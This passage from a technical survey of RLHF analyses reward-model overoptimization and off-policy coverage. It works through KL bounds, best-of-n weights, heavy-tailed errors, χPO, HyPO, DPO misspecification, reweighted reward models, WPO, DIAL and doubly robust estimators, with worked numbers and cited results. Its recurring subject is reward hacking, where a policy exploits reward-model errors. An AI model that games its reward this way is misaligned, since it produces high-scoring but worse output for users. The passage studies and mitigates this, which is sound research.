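σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the chance that a given response could answer a new prompt. The limit stops rising once the KL divergence reaches about ln(pM), so ten times as much feedback raises that point by only 2.3 nats. Even if p were 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The logarithm matches the earlier result that the number of records needed to evaluate a policy grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

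The proof assumes that a comparison provides no information about responses outside the log. Real reward models do generalize, and the experiment depended on this because it tested them on new prompts and responses. The results therefore support the formula more than the explanation behind it. The larger datasets also had more prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the gains may have come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and RL-trained models to future work.

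The usual warning signs can be unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test with n up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 nats. The standard Bradley–Terry model scored its chosen responses higher than the other two models scored theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley–Terry choices lowest.

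*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied an objective that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the starting model. At similar KL divergences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed severe overoptimization, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

### Best-of-n limits every weight

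Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. A response has to appear among the n draws before the reward model can choose it, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability.

If no two responses have the same score, we can calculate the weights exactly. A response that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's responses has importance weight n · uⁿ⁻¹, which approaches n for the highest scores. The average squared weight is n² / (2n − 1), so in a large log the ESS is (2n − 1) / n² of the records. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The last column of the table gives the ESS for a policy with the same KL divergence whose log weights are normally distributed, as in the earlier examples.

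| n | Largest weight | KL divergence (nats) | ESS as a share of the records | ESS share with normal log weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 44% | 28% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.8 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.2% | 0.0007% |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.003% | 0.0000002% |

In the running example, if the reward model correctly ranks C highest, best-of-16 raises the share of C from 1% to 15%. Reaching the fine-tuned model's 70% requires best-of-120.

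The cap also limits the damage when a reward model overrates a rare response, but it loosens as n grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where the chosen responses fall short of the best policy by an amount that grows with √n times the reward model's error.

RL has no such cap, because each update starts from the model the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, though it eventually reached a higher gold score. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

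### How a small KL divergence can hide an enormous weight

Suppose the logging policy writes a certain response once in 10 billion times, and training moves 1% of the model's probability to it. All other responses become 1% less likely. The KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 10⁻¹⁰) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) = 0.184 − 0.010 = 0.174 nats

This is slightly less than the KL divergence of best-of-2 sampling, but the effect on the weights is very different.

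| | Best-of-2 | Moving 1% to the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 100 million |
| ESS share in an unlimited log | 75% | 0.0001% |

The KL divergence stays small because the rare response makes up only 1% of the model's output and the logarithm of 100 million is about 18. An ordinary log wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would almost certainly lack the rare response and so have a measured ESS of 100%. Any single long text has a tiny probability, so in practice the danger comes from a whole kind of response whose combined probability is this low.

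A modest error in the reward model can cause such a shift. The policy that maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). Suppose β is 0.05 and all other responses have the same reward. A reward lead of 0.92 then raises the rare response from one in 10 billion to 1% of the output. In the Bradley–Terry model, that lead means people would prefer the response to a typical one about 72% of the time. A lead of 1.15, which corresponds to a 76% preference, would raise it to half of the output.

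### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit on the KL divergence can give no protection at all, depending on how often the starting model's responses receive extremely high scores. The scores are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Training could raise the share of responses that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which would add 1.5 to the average score with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.013 nats. Raising the share that scores above a million to one in a million would add the same 1.5 with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, adding 1 to the average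 in this way would require a divergence of about 1 nat, however high the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise much under a small KL limit, so nearly all of the extra score is error. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. Training may not find such a policy, however.

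They also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit. This holds if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed with no upper limit.

This holds only if the reward model's errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. The reward model is then right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling responses with large errors. As we select for higher scores, average quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of the middling responses need a smaller error to reach a given score. Either way, selecting more strongly eventually stops improving quality.

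To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Mixing the highest-scoring one into 1% of the chat model's output would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

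These tests could easily miss a rare kind of response that the reward model overrates. A sample of 16,000 would almost certainly not include one that appears once in 10 billion responses, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only part of the possible text. Light tails also don't explain the falling curves in Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are related in practice, so the responses with the largest errors tend to be bad.

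### Penalizing the squared weights

Limiting or rescaling the reward rules out heavy tails, but the weights can still be large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a KL penalty allows weights of up to about exp(20), or 485 million.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a *chi-squared penalty*, which is β times the average importance weight over the model's own responses. That average equals the average squared weight over the logging policy's responses, so the penalty increases as the ESS falls. If rewards range from 0 to R, each weight is at most about 1 + R/β, or 21 in this case.

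In the earlier example of a response that appears once in 10 billion and leads by 0.92, the combined penalty limits its weight to about 17, so it would still appear fewer than two times in a billion.

The chi-squared penalty also makes good responses less likely. In the running example, suppose the reward model is exactly right about A, B and C, with rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty alone writes C 95% of the time, but adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 7%. Lowering β to 0.005 with both penalties raises C's share to 62%. The very rare response would then have a weight of about 180 but still be practically absent.

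Huang and colleagues describe a case in which adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty helps. A common answer with a reward of 0.5 makes up half of the starting model's output. Two rare answers have rewards of 1 and 0, and everything else has a reward of 0. Suppose each rare answer appears 0.5% of the time. There is a 13% chance that a log of 100 comparisons contains neither, and a reward model trained on that log could swap their rewards. If it does, training with only the KL penalty and β = 0.1 raises the bad rare answer to 60% of the output and lowers the average reward from 0.26 to 0.20. With the chi-squared penalty added, the bad answer makes up 3% of the output and the average reward rises to 0.47.

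χPO is a small change to DPO. DPO treats β · ln w as the reward of a response, where w is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. It adjusts the model until these rewards fit the logged choices as well as possible. χPO replaces β · ln w with β · (w + ln w).

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO falls short of any other policy by an amount that grows with

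√( average squared weight of the other policy / number of comparisons )

χPO can therefore compete with every policy that the logs cover well, even if they cover others badly. The comparable guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn.

The theorem requires that the reference model wrote the compared responses, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty, and that the rewards implied by its weights stay within a fixed range. Huang and colleagues prove that, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee in general. The best β also depends on quantities that developers don't know. In the earlier example of 1,000-token responses, the guarantee would be of little use because the average squared weight was 485 million, even though the two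 models differed by only 0.01 nats per token.

In preliminary tests, both algorithms trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with baseline summaries. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
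| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much less sensitive to the settings, but the comparison favours it because the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty. With the best settings for each, the difference of 0.7 percentage points is within the margin of error. χPO also got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RL

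DPO learns only from logged responses, so it has no direct control over the model's other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RL that uses a reward model and a KL penalty. Both methods start from the same logged comparisons, but in RL the model also writes new responses during training. The KL penalty applies to these new responses, and no one has to rate them.

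*Global coverage* sets one limit on the importance weights of every policy that the model could learn. For text, this limit would have to be at least about 10⁶⁰, since a single memorized response can have a weight that large. *Partial coverage* limits the weights only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

To show how DPO fails without global coverage, Song and colleagues use a case with three possible responses, of which the reference model can produce only two. Suppose DPO's reward estimates for those two are each just 0.01 too low. With β = 0.05, this error multiplies each response's probability by exp(−0.01 / 0.05) ≈ 0.82. The remaining 18% goes to the third response, which appears nowhere in the logs. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so the reward minus the KL penalty is minus infinity.

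The KL divergence is infinite only when the violation is structural, which an unaltered softmax rules out. But the same shift can happen when the violation is only practical. If the reference model wrote the third response once in 10 billion times, the KL divergence would be finite, but the trained model would still write an unrated response 18% of the time.

Song and colleagues prove that RL can do well with partial coverage. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, RL with a KL penalty ends within 2R/β nats of the reference model. Its shortfall is then at most proportional to the largest weight of any policy within that distance, multiplied by the reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses. But with R = 1 and β = 0.05, that limit is 40 nats, which allows enormous weights, and Song and colleagues note that weights can be exponentially large even when the KL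 divergence is finite.

Their remedy, *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), combines DPO with a KL penalty on new, unrated responses from the model being trained. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
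| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also did better than DPO at fine-tuning a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of another model, its length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before fine-tuning, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, its score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO, but only to 8.09 after HyPO.

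HyPO reduced the loss of overlap but didn't come close to removing it. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even the smallest divergence in the table, 27 nats, is about 0.5 nats per token, 50 times the difference in the worked example. The exponential of 27 is over 500 billion, far more than the number of records in any log of human feedback. The higher win rates show that models can improve well beyond the range in which importance weights are useful, but establishing this required new judgements from GPT-4.

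### Global coverage is not sufficient for DPO

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO does well under global coverage if its implied rewards are accurate on responses from the reference model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how DPO can fail when those rewards are inaccurate.

In their example, a model chooses between three responses with true rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). It starts by writing each one a third of the time, so no policy can have a weight above 3, and coverage is excellent. But the model has only one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

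best: exp(−θ), middle: exp(θ), worst: 1

The model can't make the middle response more likely relative to the worst without making the best response less likely. If nearly all the logged comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO raises θ to fit them, to about 0.5 when β = 2. The best response then falls from 33% to 19% of the output, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.88. If most comparisons had been between the best and middle responses, DPO would have lowered θ and raised the average reward.

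More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the model can't represent the true rewards. RL with an accurate reward model would still improve this model's average reward, because it would take all three rewards into account. Real language models have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible responses, so they have a milder form of the same limitation.

Gopalan and colleagues also question the counterexample with the unseen third response. That counterexample shows that nearly accurate rewards can accompany a bad policy, but it is unclear whether DPO would produce that policy. Their own example avoids this objection because they derive the policy that DPO produces.

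AuxDPO modifies DPO by giving each logged response an extra adjustable score during training, so the model's probabilities don't have to account for every preference on their own. It restricts these scores to changes in reward that would not affect the result of RL when the model stays close to its starting point. After AuxDPO training on general preference data, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, so these figures don't measure whether people would prefer the model's responses.

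## Can old preference labels be reweighted to fit a changed model?

New comparisons are expensive, so some researchers try to reuse old ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model several times during fine-tuning, each time giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the changed model is likely to write.

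A reward model can be wrong about new text even after learning from unlimited old comparisons. This happens if the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. Fitting then finds the best compromise, which depends on which responses are common in the training data.

Suppose answers are short, medium or long, and the true reward is 1 for medium answers and 0 for the others. The reward model can only change its score by a fixed amount for each step up in length. If the old model writes 50% short, 40% medium and 10% long answers, the best fit adds 0.34 per step, because most of the informative comparisons are between short and medium answers. If the changed model writes 5% short, 35% medium and 60% long answers, the best fit to comparisons of its answers subtracts 0.54 per step. More comparisons from the old model would only make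 the estimate of 0.34 more precise, and training on that score would make the answers even longer.

A reward model that could score each length separately would learn the true rewards from the old comparisons without reweighting, as long as each length appeared often enough. The case for reweighting is therefore strongest when the reward model is simple relative to the preferences it has to fit.

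### The weight of a comparison

A comparison contains two responses, y and y′, so its importance weight is the product of two ratios:

w(x, y, y′) = [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] · [ π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ]

People's choice between two given texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so the probability of that choice cancels out of the weights. If the old data could have included any pair of responses the changed model can produce, the weighted average loss on old comparisons equals, in expectation, the ordinary loss on new comparisons between the changed model's responses.

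Multiplying two ratios makes the weights more extreme. In the running example, a comparison between B and C has a weight of 2.22 × 70 = 156, and one between two Cs has a weight of 4,900. If the old model wrote the two responses independently, the average squared weight of a comparison is the square of the average squared weight of a single response. The ESS therefore falls from 2.0% of the records to 0.04%, so 10,000 comparisons have an ESS of about four.

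Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama prove a limit on the error of the reweighted reward model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on the changed model's text exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4 · W · R + W · C · √( 2 · ln(2/δ) / N )

W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and N is the number of comparisons. R measures how well the reward model could fit random labels and shrinks as N grows.

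The second term is about 0.011 · W with the 278,496 comparisons in the paper's experiments, rewards between −1 and 1, and δ = 5%. At W = 4,900 the term is 54, although the loss itself can't exceed 2.13. The term stays below 0.1 only if W is at most 9, so neither response could be more than about three times as likely as before.

Reweighting can't supply preferences for text that is missing from the logs. *Beyond IPS* (2026) uses similar weights to train one reward model for several candidate advertising policies. It defines its target as the candidates' behaviour restricted to what the logging policy can produce.

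### The algorithm and its results

Recalculating the weights after every update would be too slow, so off-policy corrected reward modeling works in rounds:

1. Calculate the weight of each old comparison under the current model. In the first round, every weight is 1.
2. Train a reward model on the weighted comparisons.
3. Train the language model with PPO on 100,000 samples. The KL penalty measures its distance from the model at the start of the round.
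4. Reset the optimizer and the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, then start the next round.

In the main experiments, a reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human labellers. For each pair of responses from the starting model, it labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human choices. The same reward model compared the trained models' responses with reference answers, and the table shows the share of comparisons each trained model won. *Weighted preference optimization* (WPO) is a reweighted version of DPO, described below.

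| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | Corrected, 2 rounds | Corrected, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
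| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The gains are large on summaries and small on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements for Pythia 1B's summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight processors, only about 19% longer than the 549 minutes for PPO.

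### What do the weights contribute?

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama weighted the comparisons almost equally. They raised each weight to the power 0.001 to reduce the variance, which turns a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. They also used mixture weights that can't exceed 10, so no comparison had a final weight above 1.002. A comparison with an original weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰ still had a final weight of 0.90. With all the final weights between 0.90 and 1.002, the ESS is at least 99.7% of the number of comparisons, whatever the overlap.

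Exact weights would probably have been unusable. The smallest KL divergence that Song and colleagues measured after training on similar summaries was 27 nats. At that divergence, the log weight of a pair of the trained model's own responses averages 54, which corresponds to a weight of about 10²³.

The appendix suggests choosing the power so that the weight is roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios. It states that 0.001 approximately achieves this for the chat responses, which have up to 106 tokens. But the geometric mean over 106 tokens requires a power of 1/106, or about 0.01, which is ten times as large. The win rate showed no clear trend with the power. In single runs with two rounds, it was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

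Another set of single runs with Pythia 1B separates some of the method's parts:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimizer and reward-prediction network | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving only the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, 2 rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, 3 rounds | 71.7% |

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama emphasize that neither partial version matches the full method. Weaker KL penalties in ordinary PPO also helped, but not as much as the full method. But moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 points of the full method's gain, which is 9.0 points after two rounds and 12.1 after three. The remaining 1.1 points after two rounds are within the variation between runs, since the three runs in the main experiment had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The remaining 4.2 points after three rounds are harder to attribute to that variation.

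Even those points need not come from the weights, because the full method also trains a new reward model in each round. If training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty in each of three rounds, and each round starts from the last, the exp(reward / β) factors from the three rounds combine into

exp( (reward₁ + reward₂ + reward₃) / β )

One round would produce this policy if it used the average of the three reward models and a penalty of β/3. Averaging cancels some of the reward models' chance errors, even if all the comparisons have equal weight. The paper cites earlier research in which groups of reward models improved training. It reports no run with a power of 0, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights and keep everything else the same.

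Later work by the same lead author strengthens the case for the KL reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used the same summarization task and 8-billion-parameter judge. It moved the reference at regular intervals and never retrained the reward model.

| Model | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
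|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Pythia 1B gained more from this change alone than it had from the full method in 2025, though the training algorithm and settings were different. Qwen 1.5B gained nothing, whereas the full method had raised it from 80.5% to 89.6%. Qwen's earlier gain may have come from retraining the reward model, with or without weights.

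Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that long training after each reset leads the model to "flat" regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. Sharp peaks in the reward are more likely to be errors, because people's preferences rarely change abruptly between similar responses. They checked this by having the judge label new responses during training. Within each round, the reward model's error on those responses fell as the gradient shrank, though the reward model stayed the same. Its accuracy therefore depends on which new text the language model produces, as well as how far that text is from the logs. Their proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, and they warn that the reward can also be wrong in a flat region.

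A toy problem in the 2025 paper gives clearer support for the theory behind the weights. Each "response" was a point in a plane, the reward model had four hidden units, and the weights were exact. Ordinary PPO stalled, while three rounds of reweighting produced a policy close to the best possible one. A policy over two numbers can keep enough overlap with the old one for exact weights to work, but a policy over hundreds of tokens usually can't.

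### Using only the current model's probability

Many public datasets contain responses from several models, but no one recorded the probabilities those models gave them. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do without these probabilities by multiplying DPO's loss on each comparison by the current model's probabilities of the two responses. They justify this by imagining that the current model repeatedly wrote pairs of responses and we kept only the pairs already labeled in the log. Each logged pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities.

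A logged response's target probability is a correct importance weight only if the old model wrote every response equally often, as the appendix on off-policy correction shows. In the running example, these weights give A 78% of the total, B 16% and C 6%, while the correct shares are 10%, 20% and 70%.

The probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with the geometric mean, over the tokens, of

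π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / Σ π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)²

The sum runs over the vocabulary and equals the average probability of a token the model samples at that point. Dividing by this sum gives the model's own responses weights near 1, even on prompts where the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

The WPO experiments used 63,000 comparisons between other models' responses and averaged five runs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. New labels helped much more. DPO alone reached 37.9% and 44.2% when GPT-4 Turbo labeled fresh responses from the starting model, along with one GPT-4 Turbo response per prompt.

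A further test casts doubt on the idea that WPO works by correcting the distribution. An importance correction needs the probabilities of both responses, but weighting only by the rejected response's probability worked about as well as the full method. Weighting only by the preferred response's probability usually did worse than DPO. WPO may help mainly because it puts less weight on suppressing bad responses the model would rarely write.

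WPO beats DPO in only three of the six tests in Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's results table, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO keeps DPO's objective, which depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses. A model can widen that gap by making both responses less likely, and WPO's weights don't control which other responses become more likely instead.

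*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Phuc et al., 2025) brings the reference policy back into the weight and caps the result. In its experiments with a weak KL penalty, most competing methods overoptimized, while the paper's method did not and stayed at a much lower KL divergence. This is probably in part because logged responses lose weight as the model moves away from them, which slows training automatically. The slowdown protects the model from bad extrapolation but provides no information about its new responses.

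### Matching new responses to old ones

DIAL, the method in Wu and Choudhury's *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), trains a reward model without importance weights, using labelled comparisons from one source of text and unlabelled text from another. A second network, the critic, learns to tell the two sources apart using the reward model's embeddings. The reward model learns to predict the labelled preferences while making its embeddings of the two sources too similar for the critic to distinguish.

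The critic estimates the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance can be finite even if the distributions have no text in common.

| Labelled text | Unlabelled text | Without DIAL | With DIAL | With labels for the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
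| 10 safety comparisons | 130,000 examples of the same kind | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student essays | Whole essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The first two rows give the accuracy of predicted preferences, and the third gives the correlation with human scores. DIAL did as well as labelled data on the translations, where only the language changed. On whole essays, which differ more from the labelled text, it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

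Wu and Choudhury also adapted a reward model during PPO. They used 227 prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, the current language model wrote one response to each, and DIAL matched the reward model's embeddings of these responses to its embeddings of the old responses. Over three runs, the language model learned faster and did better on new prompts than with a fixed reward model. The task was narrow, however, because only the choice between complying and refusing counted.

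Their theorem states that the error on new text is at most the error on old text plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, where K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar texts. The proof does not account for people's preferences changing abruptly between such texts. If two drugs have different correct doses, answers about them can be nearly identical in wording while the preferences are reversed. A reward model that is right about the first drug could then be wrong about the second, however small the distance.

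Matching can also erase the difference that fine-tuning produced. Because C is rare in the logs and common in the new model's output, the embeddings of the two sets can match perfectly only if the reward model embeds most Cs like As or Bs. It would then give a worked explanation much the same score as a stock answer. DIAL suits changes that don't affect people's preferences, but unlabelled text isn't enough to identify them.

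### Doubly robust preference alignment

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the doubly robust estimator from ratings to comparisons. They estimate the *total preference*, the probability that a person prefers the target policy's response to the logging policy's. A preference model ĝ predicts the chance that a person prefers one response to another. The direct part of the estimate averages its predictions for new responses from the target policy against logged ones. Each logged comparison of y₁ with y₂ then adds the correction

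½ · [ w(x, y₁) − w(x, y₂) ] · [ z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂) ]

where w is the importance weight of a single response, and z is 1 if the person preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise.

If the preference model gives C an even chance against A and the person chooses C, the correction is ½ × (70 − 0.11) × 0.5 = 17.5. In a log of 100 comparisons, this one record raises the estimate by 0.17.

The estimate converges to the truth if either the preference model or the logging probabilities are right. To test this, Xu and colleagues had a sentiment classifier label film reviews written by a language model, so the true total preference was known (0.681). They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the logging probabilities with those of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, or both. Over 500 simulations, the error fell substantially with more data if at least one component was right, but hardly fell beyond 800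 comparisons if both were wrong.

This robustness applies to errors in the two models, not to a lack of overlap. The theorems assume a constant upper bound on the ratio of the target policy's probabilities to the logging policy's. For training, they require global coverage, as DPO does. The published error rates omit the constant, which could be extremely large for text. As with ratings, if C is missing from the log, the estimate for C depends entirely on the preference model.

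In practice, Xu and colleagues clip the ratios, which weakens the guarantee for the responses that changed most.

They also trained models to maximize the estimate and used GPT-4o to compare the results. On Reddit summaries, their doubly robust method beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. But unlike DPO, it draws new responses from the model during training, so the correction may not explain the wins. PPO also draws new responses, so it is a fairer comparison. On conversations, the doubly robust method beat PPO in 57% of comparisons when both used the same type of preference model.

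## What can be learned where the logs hold no evidence?

If C never appears in the log, any estimate of the fine-tuned model's value depends on an assumption about C. The standard estimators have an assumption built in. IPS, for example, treats C as if its rating were zero. Developers can instead choose the assumption deliberately.

| Approach | What takes the place of overlap |
|---|---|
| Collect ratings of the new model's responses | The new raters react as future users will |
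| Match responses by meaning | An outcome model makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings |
| Ask a coarser question | The logs cover the broader categories that the question uses |
| Report bounds | Ratings can't go beyond the ends of the scale |

### Rating the new model's own responses

New ratings require no assumption about unlogged text, because any response the new model gives can enter the sample. Old ratings are still useful when developers can pay for only a few new ones. Suppose people rate responses thumbs up (1) or thumbs down (0), the log contains 91 responses of kind A, 9 of kind B and none of kind C, and developers can pay for 50 new ratings. The developers can measure the shares of A, B and C in the new model's output without any ratings, by generating many responses. They can then average all the ratings for each kind, old and new, and weight the averages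 by those shares to estimate the new model's average rating.

| Use of the 50 new ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random responses, ignoring the log | 0.057 |
| Random responses, plus the logged ratings of A and B | 0.042 |
| 40 Cs and 10 Bs, plus the logged ratings of A and B | 0.040 |

The last row uses *Neyman allocation*, which sets the number of ratings for each kind of response in proportion to its share of the output times the standard deviation of its ratings. Most of the improvement comes from reusing the log. Choosing which responses to rate adds little here, because 70% of a random sample is already C.

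In published work, choosing which examples to label has also saved only a moderate number of labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to decide which benchmark questions to label when testing a larger one. On a set of exam questions, 144 chosen labels measured the larger model's performance as accurately as 200 random ones. People's reactions to open-ended text may be harder to predict, which would reduce the savings.

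Targeting helps much more with rare responses. If 1 in 1,000 of the new model's responses gives dangerous advice, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none. If a distance check flags 1% of the responses, including all the dangerous ones, a sample of 50 flagged responses would contain about five dangerous ones.

Because real responses have no category labels, developers can group several thousand new ones by their embeddings. They can then count the logged ratings near each group and choose responses mainly from groups that are common in the new output but have few logged ratings nearby. If they have both models' probabilities, they can also look for new responses with very large importance weights. They should calculate these weights on new responses because the log may contain no responses of the kind they are looking for.

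Choosing responses this way would bias a plain average, but developers can correct for it because they set the selection probabilities themselves. Let q be the chance of sending a new response for rating, and let s be 1 if they sent it and 0 if not. With N new responses ỹ,

V̂ = (1/N) Σ m̂(xⱼ, ỹⱼ) + (1/N) Σ (sⱼ / qⱼ) · [ rⱼ − m̂(xⱼ, ỹⱼ) ]

This is a doubly robust estimator whose weights, 1/q, are known exactly. Developers can limit these weights by giving every response at least a small chance of selection, which also guards against responses that the distance check misses. The estimator is most efficient when q is proportional to the typical size of the outcome model's error. That error could be large where a response has few logged neighbours or a large importance weight.

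Part of the budget can also go to cheaper, less accurate raters. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues for dividing an evaluation between these raters and more accurate, expensive ones.

New data can also correct confounding, for example when users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine a large confounded log with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and with replays of each candidate model on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the replays are enough to identify the models' values. The log only reduces the estimation error, by an amount that depends on how closely the outcome of interest follows patterns in the log. The experiment must still include responses like those of the candidate models, or the new data will also lack evidence about them.

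### Matching responses by meaning

Two responses can express the same idea in different words, and people may react to them in the same way. OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, uses this to evaluate a new model without either model's probabilities:

1. Collect rated responses from the old model and unrated responses from the new one.
2. Let an outcome model, such as a panel of AI judges, score both sets.
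3. Convert each prompt and response into an embedding, and measure the distance from every logged response to every new one.
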